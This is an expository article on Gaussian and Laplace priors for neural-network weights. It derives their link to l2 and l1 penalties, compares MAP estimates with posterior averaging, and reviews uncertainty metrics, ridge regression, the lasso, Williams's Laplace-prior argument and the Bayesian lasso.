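# Gaussian and Laplace priors on neural network weights: their link to l2 and l1 penalties and their effect on uncertainty estimates

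## Weights, priors and the measurement of uncertainty

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A weight prior is a probability distribution over those numbers that a modeller fixes before taking the training labels into account. The two most familiar priors are the Gaussian and the Laplace. The Gaussian is the bell curve, with a density for each weight w proportional to exp(−w²/2s²). The Laplace has a density proportional to exp(−|w|/b), with a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the Gaussian. The prior scale, s for the Gaussian and b for the Laplace, sets the width of the distribution. The Gaussian prior corresponds to the l2 penalty and the Laplace prior to the l1 penalty, both standard ways of keeping weights small during training. The priors also affect how confident a network's predictions are, and the effect depends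 on whether the predictions come from one setting of the weights or from many.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) credits the idea of treating a network's weights as uncertain quantities to David MacKay's work of 1992 and Radford Neal's of 1995.

### From inputs to probabilities

A neural network with weights w maps an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, to an output f(x, w). It computes this output in layers. As Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to every result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights.

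Comparing outputs with data requires a rule that turns an output into a probability for what actually happened. This rule is the likelihood, p(y | x, w). In regression, where the target y is a number, the usual assumption is that y equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The negative logarithm of the likelihood is then

(y − f(x, w))² / 2σ² + terms that do not depend on w,

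so weights that make the data probable are weights that make the squared errors small. Some networks have a second output for σ², which lets the noise level vary from input to input.

In classification the network produces one score z for each of K classes, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y = k | x, w) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)).

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the network's confidence.

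Training searches for weights that make the training labels probable. At each step, the algorithm computes the slope of the negative log-likelihood with respect to every weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. With large datasets, it estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

A network with more weights than training examples can often fit its training labels almost perfectly, including the incorrect ones. A network that fits the training data well but new data poorly has overfitted, and researchers check for this on examples kept out of training. A regulariser is any device that counteracts overfitting. The most relevant here is a penalty on the weights, where training minimises the negative log-likelihood plus λ times some measure of the weights' size, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Arbel and colleagues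 point out that large networks can also generalise well without any explicit regulariser, partly because stochastic gradient descent tends towards solutions with small weights.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Let D stand for the training data. Bayes' rule combines the prior p(w) with the likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D).

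The term p(D | w) is the product of the likelihoods of all the training examples. The denominator p(D), the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior. It is the same for every w, so it does not affect which weights are more probable. MacKay used it to choose the prior scale. The log-posterior is the log-likelihood plus the log-prior plus a constant, and the log-prior acts as a penalty.

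There are two main ways to use the posterior. One is to find the single weight setting at which its density is highest, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate, and to predict with that setting alone. The other is posterior averaging, which many papers call Bayesian model averaging. It takes the predictions of all weight settings and weights each by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

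Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of realistic size. In practice, one draws M weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation of it, and averages their predictions.

MAP prediction and posterior averaging can disagree sharply even when there is only one weight. Suppose a two-class classifier gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wx)), and the posterior for w is a Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The MAP estimate is w = 2. At the input x = 1, the MAP prediction for class A is 0.88, while the posterior average is about 0.78. At x = 5, the MAP prediction is above 0.9999, but the average is only 0.84. About 16% of the posterior lies on negative values of w, which favour class B. Increasing x moves the prediction for each value of w closer to 0 or 1 but doesn't change that 16%, so the average never rises much above 0.84.

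### Noise in the data and doubt about the weights

That example contains two sources of uncertainty. The first is noise in the data, or aleatoric uncertainty. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrate it with a ruler. Someone who measures a table repeatedly gets slightly different readings, and taking more readings does not make the ruler less noisy. The second is doubt about the weights, or epistemic uncertainty. A classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat will fail on many cats, but more photographs of cats would help.

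In regression, the total predictive variance is the sum of a data part and a weight part. If M weight settings each predict a mean and a noise variance, the data part is the average of the noise variances and the weight part is the variance of the means. Three settings that predict 18, 20 and 22 degrees, each with a noise variance of 4, give a data part of 4, a weight part of 2.7 and a total of 6.7. A MAP estimate supplies only the data part, because it is a single setting and predicts only one mean.

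In classification, one cannot tell which kind of uncertainty is present from the averaged probabilities alone. If two networks both give a photograph a 0.5 probability of showing a cat, the average is 0.5, but it is also 0.5 if they give 0.99 and 0.01. The usual remedy is to compute the entropy of the averaged prediction, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, and subtract the average entropy of the individual predictions. The difference is close to zero for the first pair and large for the second. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the split between the two kinds of uncertainty is a modelling convention, not a property of the data. The same variation can count as noise under one model and as ignorance under another, for instance if the second model has an input that explains it.

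### Approximating the posterior

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws weight settings by simulating a particle that slides over a landscape defined by the posterior density, with an accept-or-reject step to correct the simulation's errors. Given enough time, it samples from the true posterior. Every step of the simulation uses the whole training set, so HMC requires an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 specialised processors. Their run on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data. Their samples are the closest the field has to a reference posterior for networks of practical design.

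Stochastic-gradient sampling makes it computationally practical to sample from the posterior. It follows the gradient on small batches, as ordinary training does, and adds random noise at each step so that the weights move through the posterior instead of settling at one point. The samples are biased because the common versions skip the accept-or-reject step and the batches add further noise.

Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It gives each weight an independent Gaussian and adjusts the means and variances until the product of these Gaussians is as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of quantities to train, and the approximation usually covers only one of the many separate regions where the posterior is high.

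The Laplace approximation starts from a network trained to its MAP estimate. It measures how sharply the log-posterior curves downwards there and fits a Gaussian with matching curvature to the posterior, so the Gaussian is narrower where the curvature is sharper. People use it most often with a Gaussian prior. It is unrelated to the Laplace prior, which is a peaked, non-Gaussian distribution chosen before training.

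A deep ensemble is simpler than any of these. One trains several networks separately, typically five, from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. The method began as non-Bayesian, but the networks tend to reach different high-density regions of the posterior, so some researchers regard the ensemble as a rough form of posterior averaging. The HMC experiments give this view some support. Izmailov and colleagues found that ensemble predictions were about as close to those of HMC as those of a standard stochastic-gradient sampler were, and closer than those of mean-field variational inference.

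### Measuring the quality of predictions

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. It does not depend on how confident those predictions are, so a wrong prediction assigned a probability of 0.51 lowers accuracy as much as one assigned 0.99.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p over the test examples, where p is the probability the model gave to the true answer. Lower is better. Confident mistakes raise the NLL sharply, since −log p is 4.6 when the model gives the true class a probability of 0.01 and 6.9 when it gives 0.001. Some papers report the log-likelihood instead, which is the same number with the sign reversed.

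The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, averaged over classes and examples. Lower is again better, but no single mistake can add more than a fixed amount to the score. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning a model achieves the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities.

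Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compute it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

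Take ten predictions on a problem with two classes. Five have confidence 0.9, and three of those are right. The other five have confidence 0.6, and again three are right. The gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so

ECE = (5/10) × 0.3 + (5/10) × 0 = 0.15.

If all ten confidences were 0.6, accuracy would stay at 60%, but ECE would fall to zero, NLL would fall from 0.83 to 0.67 and the Brier score would fall from 0.285 to 0.24. But ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a model with a low ECE is not necessarily useful.

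The last measure tests whether a model is less certain, as it should be, about out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs of a kind absent from the training data. Researchers mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, rank them by the model's uncertainty and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC, or AUROC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Izmailov and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred other classes, as the unfamiliar data. Posterior averaging with HMC reached an AUC of 0.857.

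One model can be better than another on some of these measures and worse on others. On a problem with two equally common classes, a model that ignores its input and always gives each class a probability of 0.5 has an ECE of zero, an accuracy of 50% and an NLL of 0.69. A model that is right 90% of the time but always has confidence 0.99 has better accuracy and a better NLL, 0.47, but a worse ECE, 0.09.

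The same thing happens in real networks. Guo and colleagues followed a 110-layer network through its training on CIFAR-100 and found a long stretch in which its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce the training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this added confidence is not justified on new data. The choice of prior can also make the measures disagree. Izmailov and colleagues compared a Gaussian prior with a mixture of two Gaussians on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. The mixture had the better ECE (0.025 against 0.029) but the worse accuracy (86.3% against 86.6%) and the worse NLL (0.317 against 0.311). These differences are small and come from one sampling run per prior, so they are poor evidence for either prior, but which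 prior looks better depends on which measure is reported.

Deep ensembles perform best on most of these measures. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the de facto gold standard, ahead of approximate Bayesian methods on accuracy, calibration and out-of-distribution detection. They add that the lead narrows when the individual members are properly calibrated, and that much of it requires several times the training compute. The Bayesian methods in such comparisons are mostly approximations that need little compute, so the ranking does not show that the posterior itself predicts badly. Izmailov and colleagues used HMC instead and obtained better accuracy and NLL than deep ensembles on both CIFAR datasets and on the film reviews, at least for test data that resembled the training data. All of these posteriors depend on the choice of prior, which the survey describes as still "under-examined".

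## How a Gaussian or Laplace prior becomes an l2 or l1 penalty

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) states in two sentences that a Gaussian prior corresponds to an l2 penalty and a Laplace prior to an l1 penalty. The constants need more care because they determine how strong a penalty a given prior implies.

### The derivation

Suppose the network has W weights and the training set has N examples. The MAP estimate minimises

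−log p(D | w) − log p(w).

In regression with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the first term is

(1/2σ²) Σ (y_n − f(x_n, w))² + N log(σ√(2π)).

Now let the weights be independent under the prior, each with the Gaussian density exp(−w²/2s²) / (s√(2π)). The joint density is a product over the weights, so its negative logarithm is a sum:

−log p(w) = (1/2s²) Σ w_j² + W log(s√(2π)).

The same step for the Laplace density, exp(−|w|/b) / 2b, gives

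−log p(w) = (1/b) Σ |w_j| + W log(2b).

As long as σ, s and b are fixed, the logarithmic terms are constants, and dropping them does not move the minimum. Multiplying everything else by 2σ² does not move it either, and clears the fraction in front of the squared errors. The MAP estimate therefore minimises

Σ (y_n − f(x_n, w))² + (σ²/s²) Σ w_j² under the Gaussian prior, and

Σ (y_n − f(x_n, w))² + (2σ²/b) Σ |w_j| under the Laplace prior.

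The Gaussian version appears in an appendix to *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020). *Sparse Deep Learning Models with the ℓ1 Regularization* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves the Laplace version for networks of any depth. No step uses the form of f, so the algebra is the same for a deep network as for a linear model. But a deep network's objective, unlike a linear model's, has many local minima, and training finds only one.

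Both coefficients contain the noise variance. With s = 1, the coefficient on the sum of squares is 4 if the noise variance is 4, and 0.25 if it is 0.25. The prior is the same in both cases, but noisier observations carry less information, so the prior counts for more. Tuning the coefficient directly sets only the ratio σ²/s², not σ and s separately. The ratio is enough for a MAP estimate, but posterior averaging requires both values because together they determine the posterior's width.

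A classification model has no noise variance. The first term is the sum of −log p(y_n | x_n, w) over the training examples, and the penalty is (1/2s²) Σ w_j² for a Gaussian prior or (1/b) Σ |w_j| for a Laplace prior.

Different weights can have different priors. If each layer has its own prior scale, it also has its own penalty strength. Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums, often have no penalty. Shen and colleagues derive this case by giving each bias a uniform prior from −M to M. The log-density is constant inside that interval, so it adds no penalty. They do this because penalising biases can make a network underfit, meaning that it fits even its training data poorly.

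### Converting between λ and the prior scale

Most training code averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it. The usual objective, which *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) presents as a strong default, is then

(1/N) Σ −log p(y_n | x_n, w) + (λ/2) Σ w_j².

Multiplying by N gives the summed negative log-likelihood plus (Nλ/2) Σ w_j². Comparing this with (1/2s²) Σ w_j² shows that

s² = 1/(Nλ).

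CIFAR-10 has N = 50,000 training images. *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* (2022) uses λ = 0.0005, a common penalty strength. These values give Nλ = 25, s² = 0.04 and s = 0.2. Training with this penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing any labels, that about 95% of the weights lie between −0.4 and 0.4.

The conversion depends on how the code defines its loss and penalty. If the penalty is λ Σ w_j², without the factor of 1/2, the same λ gives s = 0.14. If the penalty keeps that factor but the loss is the mean squared error instead of the average negative log-likelihood, s² also depends on the noise variance, and s² = 2σ²/(Nλ). For an l1 penalty of λ Σ |w_j| on the average negative log-likelihood, b = 1/(Nλ). With the numbers above, b is 0.04 and the prior's standard deviation is 0.057, so the same λ implies a much narrower prior under l1 than under l2.

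If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the implied prior narrows. With λ at 0.0005, raising N from 50,000 to 500,000 reduces s from 0.2 to 0.063. But a prior describes what the modeller believes before seeing the labels, so it should not narrow because more labels have arrived. Keeping s at 0.2 would require cutting λ to 0.00005. *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (2018) covers both options. The modeller can fix the prior, whose share of the averaged loss then shrinks toward zero as 1/N, or fix the penalty and accept a prior that narrows with N.

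Fixing the Gaussian prior and fixing λ lead to different estimates even with unlimited data. Suppose we estimate a single number w from N readings, each with noise variance σ². With a fixed Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate is the average reading multiplied by N/(N + σ²/s²), which approaches 1 as N grows. With a fixed λ, the multiplier is 1/(1 + λσ²) for every N, so the estimate stays too close to zero.

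In practice the best λ does fall as datasets grow. For *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, Wang and Aitchison (2024) trained two image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, from 80,000 to 1.28 million images, and a language model with 124 million weights on a quarter, a half and all of a text collection. The best weight decay fell roughly in proportion to 1/N, as it should under a fixed prior. This is only weak support for the Bayesian reading, because their optimiser, AdamW, applies weight decay in a way that is not exactly an l2 penalty, and their explanation does not involve a prior. They show that AdamW's weights are a moving average of recent updates, over a span of about 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate. The best span was a roughly constant number of passes through the data. A larger dataset has more steps in each pass, so λ has to fall to keep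 the span at the same number of passes.

### What each penalty does to a single weight

The slope of a penalty is how strongly it pulls a weight towards zero. For the Gaussian prior, the slope is w/s², so the pull is proportional to the weight. The Laplace prior gives a constant pull of 1/b on any nonzero weight, however small.

The simplest case has one weight w and one observation z, which equals w plus noise of variance σ². Under the Gaussian prior, the MAP estimate minimises

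(z − w)²/2σ² + w²/2s².

Setting the derivative to zero gives (w − z)/σ² + w/s² = 0, and therefore

w = z × s²/(s² + σ²).

This is proportional shrinkage: the prior multiplies every observation by the same factor, and the result is zero only if z is zero.

Under the Laplace prior, the objective is (z − w)²/2σ² + |w|/b. For positive w its derivative is (w − z)/σ² + 1/b, which is zero at w = z − σ²/b. That solution is valid only if it is positive, so z has to exceed σ²/b. Negative observations work the same way with the signs reversed. When z lies between −σ²/b and σ²/b, the objective increases in both directions from w = 0, and the minimum is exactly zero. One formula covers all the cases:

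w = sign(z) × max(|z| − σ²/b, 0).

This rule, called soft thresholding, subtracts a constant from the absolute value of every observation and sets an observation to zero if its absolute value is smaller than that constant.

For a fair comparison, let the noise variance and both prior variances be 1. The Gaussian prior then has s = 1 and halves every observation. The Laplace prior has variance 2b², so b = 0.71 and the threshold is 1.41.

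| Observation z | MAP estimate, Gaussian prior | MAP estimate, Laplace prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 5 | 8.59 |

The Laplace prior shrinks observations below 2.83 more than the Gaussian does, and larger ones less, because it puts more probability both close to zero and far from it. When both priors have variance 1, the Laplace puts 13% of its probability within 0.1 of zero, against 8% for the Gaussian, and 1.4% beyond 3 in either direction, against 0.3%. A value near 10 is therefore less improbable under the Laplace prior, so the estimate stays close to an observation of 10.

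The exact zeros come from the kink in |w| at w = 0. They occur at the posterior's peak, even though the Laplace prior is continuous and gives zero probability to a weight being exactly zero.

A Gaussian prior can also produce exact zeros if its scale is fitted to the data separately for each weight. For a single observation z with noise variance σ², the prior variance s² that maximises the evidence is z² − σ² when that is positive and 0 otherwise. With σ = 1, an observation of 0.3 gives s = 0, so the penalty is infinitely strong and the estimate is exactly zero. Hansen and Rasmussen analysed this effect for estimating a mean with known noise in *Pruning from Adaptive Regularization*, and found that such pruning can increase the error on new data when the regulariser's assumptions fit the problem badly.

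Ordinary training with an l1 penalty can also fail to set weights exactly to zero. Suppose the penalty moves a weight by 0.001 at each step and the weight is at 0.0004. The next step takes it to −0.0006 and the one after returns it to 0.0004, so it never settles at zero. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, found that stochastic gradient descent with a plain l1 penalty gave a worse trade-off between sparsity (the share of weights that are zero) and accuracy than a smooth alternative, even after they removed the smallest weights at the end of training. The alternative replaces each weight by a product, w = uv, and puts the l2 penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) on the factors. For a given w, this penalty is smallest when u and v have equal size, and its value is then λ|w|. An l2 penalty on the factors therefore acts as an l1 penalty on their product, so the effect of a penalty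 depends on how the network is parametrised.

### Ridge regression and the lasso

Both penalties were in use in linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, before they were common in deep learning. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, were concerned with inputs that are strongly correlated. If two inputs are nearly copies of each other, the data determine the sum of their coefficients well but the difference badly, and ordinary least squares can return two huge coefficients of opposite sign. With X as the matrix of inputs and y as the vector of targets, least squares computes (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Ridge regression adds a positive constant k to the diagonal:

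(XᵀX + kI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

This estimate minimises the squared error plus k times the sum of squared coefficients. Hoerl and Kennard noted that it is also the posterior mean if the coefficients have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ²/k. Setting s² = σ²/k gives k = σ²/s², which is the coefficient derived above. That derivation used the posterior's peak, which equals its mean here because the posterior in this linear problem is Gaussian.

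When the inputs are correlated, ridge regression shrinks the least-squares solution more in some directions than in others. Along a direction in which XᵀX has eigenvalue e, which measures how much the inputs vary in that direction, it multiplies the solution by e/(e + k). With k = 1, a direction with e = 10 keeps 91% of its least-squares value and one with e = 0.1 keeps 9%, so ridge regression shrinks the solution most where the data are least informative. Hoerl and Kennard proved that some positive k always gives a lower expected squared error in the coefficients than least squares, but how large k can be depends on the unknown true coefficients.

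The l1 counterpart is the lasso, which Tibshirani (1996) introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*. He wanted a method as stable as ridge regression that would also discard irrelevant inputs. The lasso minimises the squared error subject to the constraint that the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most t, which is equivalent to adding an l1 penalty. With two coefficients, the allowed region is a square standing on one corner, and the contours of the squared error are ellipses around the least-squares solution. The lasso estimate is the point where the smallest ellipse to reach the square touches it. This is often a corner, where one coefficient is zero. In ridge regression the allowed region is a disc, which has no corners, so a coefficient is rarely exactly zero.

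Tibshirani also pointed out that the lasso estimate is the posterior mode under independent Laplace priors with scale b = 1/λ. That formula omits the noise variance σ². When the penalty λ Σ |β_j| is added to the sum of squared errors, the scale is b = 2σ²/λ, as in the derivation above. Park and Casella (2008) later studied the whole posterior under such a prior, a method called the Bayesian lasso.

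Tibshirani compared the two penalties on simulated data with known coefficients. The figures below are median squared errors. He chose the lasso's constraint by generalised cross-validation, which estimates the error on new data.

| True coefficients | Least squares | Ridge | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1.5 and 2, plus five zeros | 2.79 | 3.21 | 1.93 |
| eight coefficients of 0.85 | 6.50 | 2.30 | 4.87 |
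| 5, plus seven zeros | 2.89 | 3.53 | 1.02 |
| twenty coefficients of 2 and twenty zeros | 137.3 | 57.4 | 64.9 |

The lasso did better when a few coefficients were large and the rest were zero, and ridge regression did better when all of them were moderate, as the shapes of the priors would suggest. In the last row, ridge regression did slightly better even though half of the true coefficients are zero. The inputs there were strongly correlated and the noise was large, so having some true coefficients equal to zero is not enough to make the Laplace prior the better choice.

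### Williams's argument for the Laplace prior

In linear regression, the better prior depends on the coefficients one expects. For neural networks, Peter Williams argued more generally, from first principles, that the weights should have a Laplace prior rather than a Gaussian one, in *Bayesian Regularization and Pruning Using a Laplace Prior* (Williams, 1995). He first circulated the work as a technical report (Williams, 1994), dated within weeks of Tibshirani's submission of the lasso paper.

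Williams concluded that the prior on a weight w should depend only on |w|, because of a symmetry in networks whose hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent. Since tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), reversing the sign of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. So for any network there is an equivalent one in which a given weight has the same size but the opposite sign, and no data could distinguish the two.

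The next step uses the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the most spread-out distribution consistent with the known facts, so as not to assume anything further. For a non-negative quantity with a known mean, that distribution is the exponential. If |w| has an exponential distribution and both signs are equally likely, w has a Laplace distribution whose scale b is the mean of |w|. Williams noted that fixing the mean and variance of the signed weight would give a Gaussian instead. The objection to this was that a mean of zero does not properly express the symmetry, since a distribution can have mean zero without being symmetric.

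The weak point of Williams's argument is the assumption that one knows the mean of |w| rather than the mean of w². Sign symmetry does not favour either prior, since a zero-mean Gaussian satisfies it as well as a Laplace distribution does. If one keeps the symmetry but fixes the mean of w² instead, the maximum-entropy distribution for |w| is half a bell curve, and w is Gaussian. Williams offers no argument for fixing the mean of |w|, and a footnote mentions a log-normal distribution for |w| as a possible alternative. Williams also softened the claim that the method "indicates" a Laplace prior in the 1994 abstract to "suggests" in the 1995 abstract.

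The symmetry holds for the hyperbolic tangent and the logistic function, but not for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is common in modern networks and replaces negative numbers with zero. Reversing all the signs around a ReLU unit turns max(0, a) into −max(0, −a), which is a different function, so w and −w can fit the data differently. The symmetry also does not imply that the weights are independent, because it reverses all of a unit's weights together. Williams assumed independence separately. The argument fails for weights that connect inputs directly to outputs, and Williams gave these a Gaussian prior. It also fails for linear regression, where the sign of a coefficient has a definite meaning, so it does not support the lasso.

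### Two classes of weights, and pruning

Williams's analysis of how the l1 penalty affects a trained network holds whether or not one accepts the argument for the prior. Let E be half the sum of squared errors, and let the sensitivity of the error to a weight w be |∂E/∂w|. At a minimum of the Gaussian objective, the sensitivity to each weight is (σ²/s²)|w|, so a weight can be zero only where the sensitivity to it is zero. The unpenalized error is also stationary with respect to that weight there, so a Gaussian prior with a fixed scale contributes nothing to pruning. At a minimum of the Laplace objective, the sensitivity to every nonzero weight is σ²/b, and any weight to which the error is less sensitive is exactly zero. This is the soft threshold again, applied to every weight of the network at once. Removing the connections with zero weights does not change the network's output.

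Williams's training algorithm had to find these zeros despite the kink. Whenever a weight was about to change sign, the algorithm checked whether the objective increased in both directions from zero. If it did, the algorithm froze the weight at zero permanently. It also removed any hidden unit that had lost all its incoming or all its outgoing weights.

The algorithm did not need values for b and σ² in advance. Williams averaged over all possible values of both, which gives the objective

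(N/2) log E + W log Σ |w_j|,

where W counts only the weights not yet frozen. Minimising it has the same effect as continually resetting b to the current average size of the weights and σ² to the current average squared error. But the objective has a flaw. If all the weights shrink towards zero together, the second term falls without limit while the first stays finite, so the true minimum is a network with no connections at all. The method works only because training stops at a local minimum before reaching that point.

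MacKay's *Hyperparameters* demonstrates the corresponding problem for the Gaussian prior. Four quantities, measured with noise of standard deviation 1, gave readings of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. Averaging over the prior scale before maximising gave sensible estimates, between 2.4 and 2.8 in size. When MacKay added four unmeasured quantities, which carry no information, the same method shrank the estimates for the original four to 0.04 or less in size. Choosing the scale by maximising the evidence gave estimates of about 2.8 and 2.5 in size, with or without the unmeasured quantities. Williams's recount of W is a partial remedy, because undetermined weights stop distorting the estimate of b once the algorithm has frozen them.

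Williams's experiments used a problem and data from MacKay, in which a network predicts the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its two joints. Williams trained ten networks at each size from 5 to 20 hidden units, using 200 noisy examples. Training and test errors both levelled off at around 13 hidden units because the penalty pruned the extra connections in larger networks. Under MacKay's Gaussian prior, the training error had kept falling as hidden units were added, and near 20 units it was close to the error of the best unregularised fit. MacKay had to compare the evidence for networks of different sizes and settled on about 11 or 12 units.

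A further experiment kept only one of the two outputs and started from 50 hidden units, so the network had 201 parameters for 200 examples. The penalty left fewer units when the data were noisier. For noise above 0.05, starting with 50 units instead of 20 made no significant difference to how many remained. In 500 networks that started with 20 units, the penalty set 47% of the input weights and 38% of the output weights to zero. All of these networks were tiny and learned the same simple formula, so the results demonstrate automatic pruning but are not a general comparison of the two priors. Williams measured squared error and network size, neither of which shows whether a Laplace prior makes a network's uncertainty estimates more accurate.

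## Where the correspondence between priors and penalties stops

Training with an l2 or l1 penalty finds the weights with the highest posterior density. Posterior averaging uses the whole distribution, and in a network with many weights, the highest-density point can be very different from most of that distribution.

### The peak of a high-dimensional distribution

Suppose a million weights have a Gaussian prior with s = 1 and there are no data yet, so the posterior equals the prior. The density is highest where every weight is zero, but the distance of a draw from that point is nearly always between 998 and 1,002. The squared distance is the sum of a million squared weights, each of which averages 1. This sum has a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400.

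The density at zero is about exp(500,000) times the density at a typical draw, but there is almost no volume near zero. In d dimensions, the volume of a thin shell of radius r is proportional to r^(d−1). The probability of a distance r is therefore proportional to

r^(d−1) exp(−r²/2),

which is highest at r = √(d−1), or about 1,000. A Laplace prior with the same variance also puts its draws at a distance of about 1,000.

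Data shrink the gap between the MAP estimate and typical posterior draws only in the directions they constrain. Suppose the prior is Gaussian with unit variance, and the training set fixes 50,000 directions in weight space almost exactly but carries no information about the other 950,000. The MAP estimate is zero in those 950,000 directions, while posterior draws vary as widely there as draws from the prior. A typical draw therefore lies about 975 from the MAP estimate. Weights attached to pixels that are black in every training image are unconstrained in this way.

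Whether the distance matters depends on how the weights enter the function. In a linear model with a Gaussian posterior, the average prediction equals the prediction at the peak, so the MAP estimate misses only the spread. A network is nonlinear in its weights, so its average prediction can also differ from the prediction at the peak. For example, suppose a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, wx) and the posterior for w is a standard Gaussian. At x = 1, the output at the peak is 0, but the average output is 0.40.

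### Sparse peaks without sparse draws

With a Laplace prior, the peak also differs from the rest of the posterior in having weights that are exactly zero. Return to the case of one weight w and one observation z, with noise variance 1 and prior variance 1. At z = 0.3, soft thresholding gives a MAP estimate of 0. To find the posterior mean, split the posterior at zero. On each side it is a piece of a Gaussian with variance 1, centred at z − √2 = −1.11 for positive w and at z + √2 = 1.71 for negative w. The positive side holds 57% of the probability and has a mean of 0.50, and the negative side holds 43% and has a mean of −0.41. The posterior mean is therefore

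0.57 × 0.50 − 0.43 × 0.41 = 0.11.

The posterior standard deviation is 0.61, and only 17% of the probability lies within 0.1 of zero. Because the posterior is continuous, a draw has probability 0 of being exactly zero.

| Observation z | MAP estimate, Laplace prior | Posterior mean, Laplace prior | Posterior mean, Gaussian prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1 |
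| 10 | 8.59 | 8.59 | 5 |

For small and moderate observations, the posterior means under the two priors are much closer to each other than the MAP estimates are. For large observations, the means still differ because the Laplace prior's heavier tails affect the whole posterior. Averaging over the posterior under a Laplace prior therefore preserves the effect of the heavier tails but loses the exact zeros of the MAP estimate.

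*Sparsifying Priors for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification in Model Discovery* (2021) reports the same behaviour in a regression problem with several coefficients. The posteriors under a Laplace prior were centred on the true values but so wide that samples from them were not sparse.

Posterior draws can be exactly zero only if the prior gives zero a positive probability, as a spike-and-slab prior does. Suppose such a prior puts half its probability exactly at zero and spreads the other half as a Laplace distribution with variance 1. After an observation of 0.3, 56% of the posterior draws are exactly zero.

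### The Bayesian lasso

Park and Casella (2008), in *The Bayesian Lasso*, showed how to sample from the full posterior of a linear regression with Laplace priors. They used the fact that drawing a variance from an exponential distribution with mean 2b², and then a coefficient from a zero-mean Gaussian with that variance, gives the coefficient a Laplace distribution with scale b. Their sampler draws the coefficients, the noise variance and the individual prior variances in turn, each from a standard distribution.

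"The Bayesian Lasso" applied its method to data on 442 diabetes patients with ten explanatory variables. None of the posterior medians was exactly zero, but they were close to the lasso estimates, and every lasso estimate lay well inside the corresponding 95% interval. As the penalty strength varied, the medians followed smooth paths, as ridge estimates do, but coefficients with weak support in the data approached zero faster than under ridge regression. The method also gives an interval for every coefficient, whereas the standard errors proposed earlier for the lasso were unsatisfactory, and some failed for coefficients estimated as zero.

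Even the location of the peak can be ambiguous when the noise variance is unknown. Park and Casella constructed an example with ten observations and one coefficient in which the joint posterior of the coefficient and the noise variance has two peaks. One is near a coefficient of 5 with a small noise variance, and the other is near a coefficient of 0 with a noise variance about 23 times as large. They guaranteed a single peak by making the prior scale proportional to the noise standard deviation.

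The diabetes data had many more observations than coefficients. In *Bayesian linear regression with sparse priors*, Castillo, Schmidt-Hieber and van der Vaart (2014) studied a harder case, with n unknown numbers each observed once with noise of variance 1. The lasso does well here when most of the numbers are zero and 1/b is about √(2 log n), but they proved that the full posterior under the same Laplace prior does not. If all the true values are zero, the posterior probability of a ball around the truth tends to zero as n grows when the ball's radius is a small enough multiple of b√n.

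When n = 10,000, the threshold is 4.29. There is an 84% chance that no observation exceeds it, in which case the lasso estimate is exactly right. A typical draw from the posterior, however, lies more than 30 away from the truth, because each of its 10,000 coordinates is off by about 0.3.

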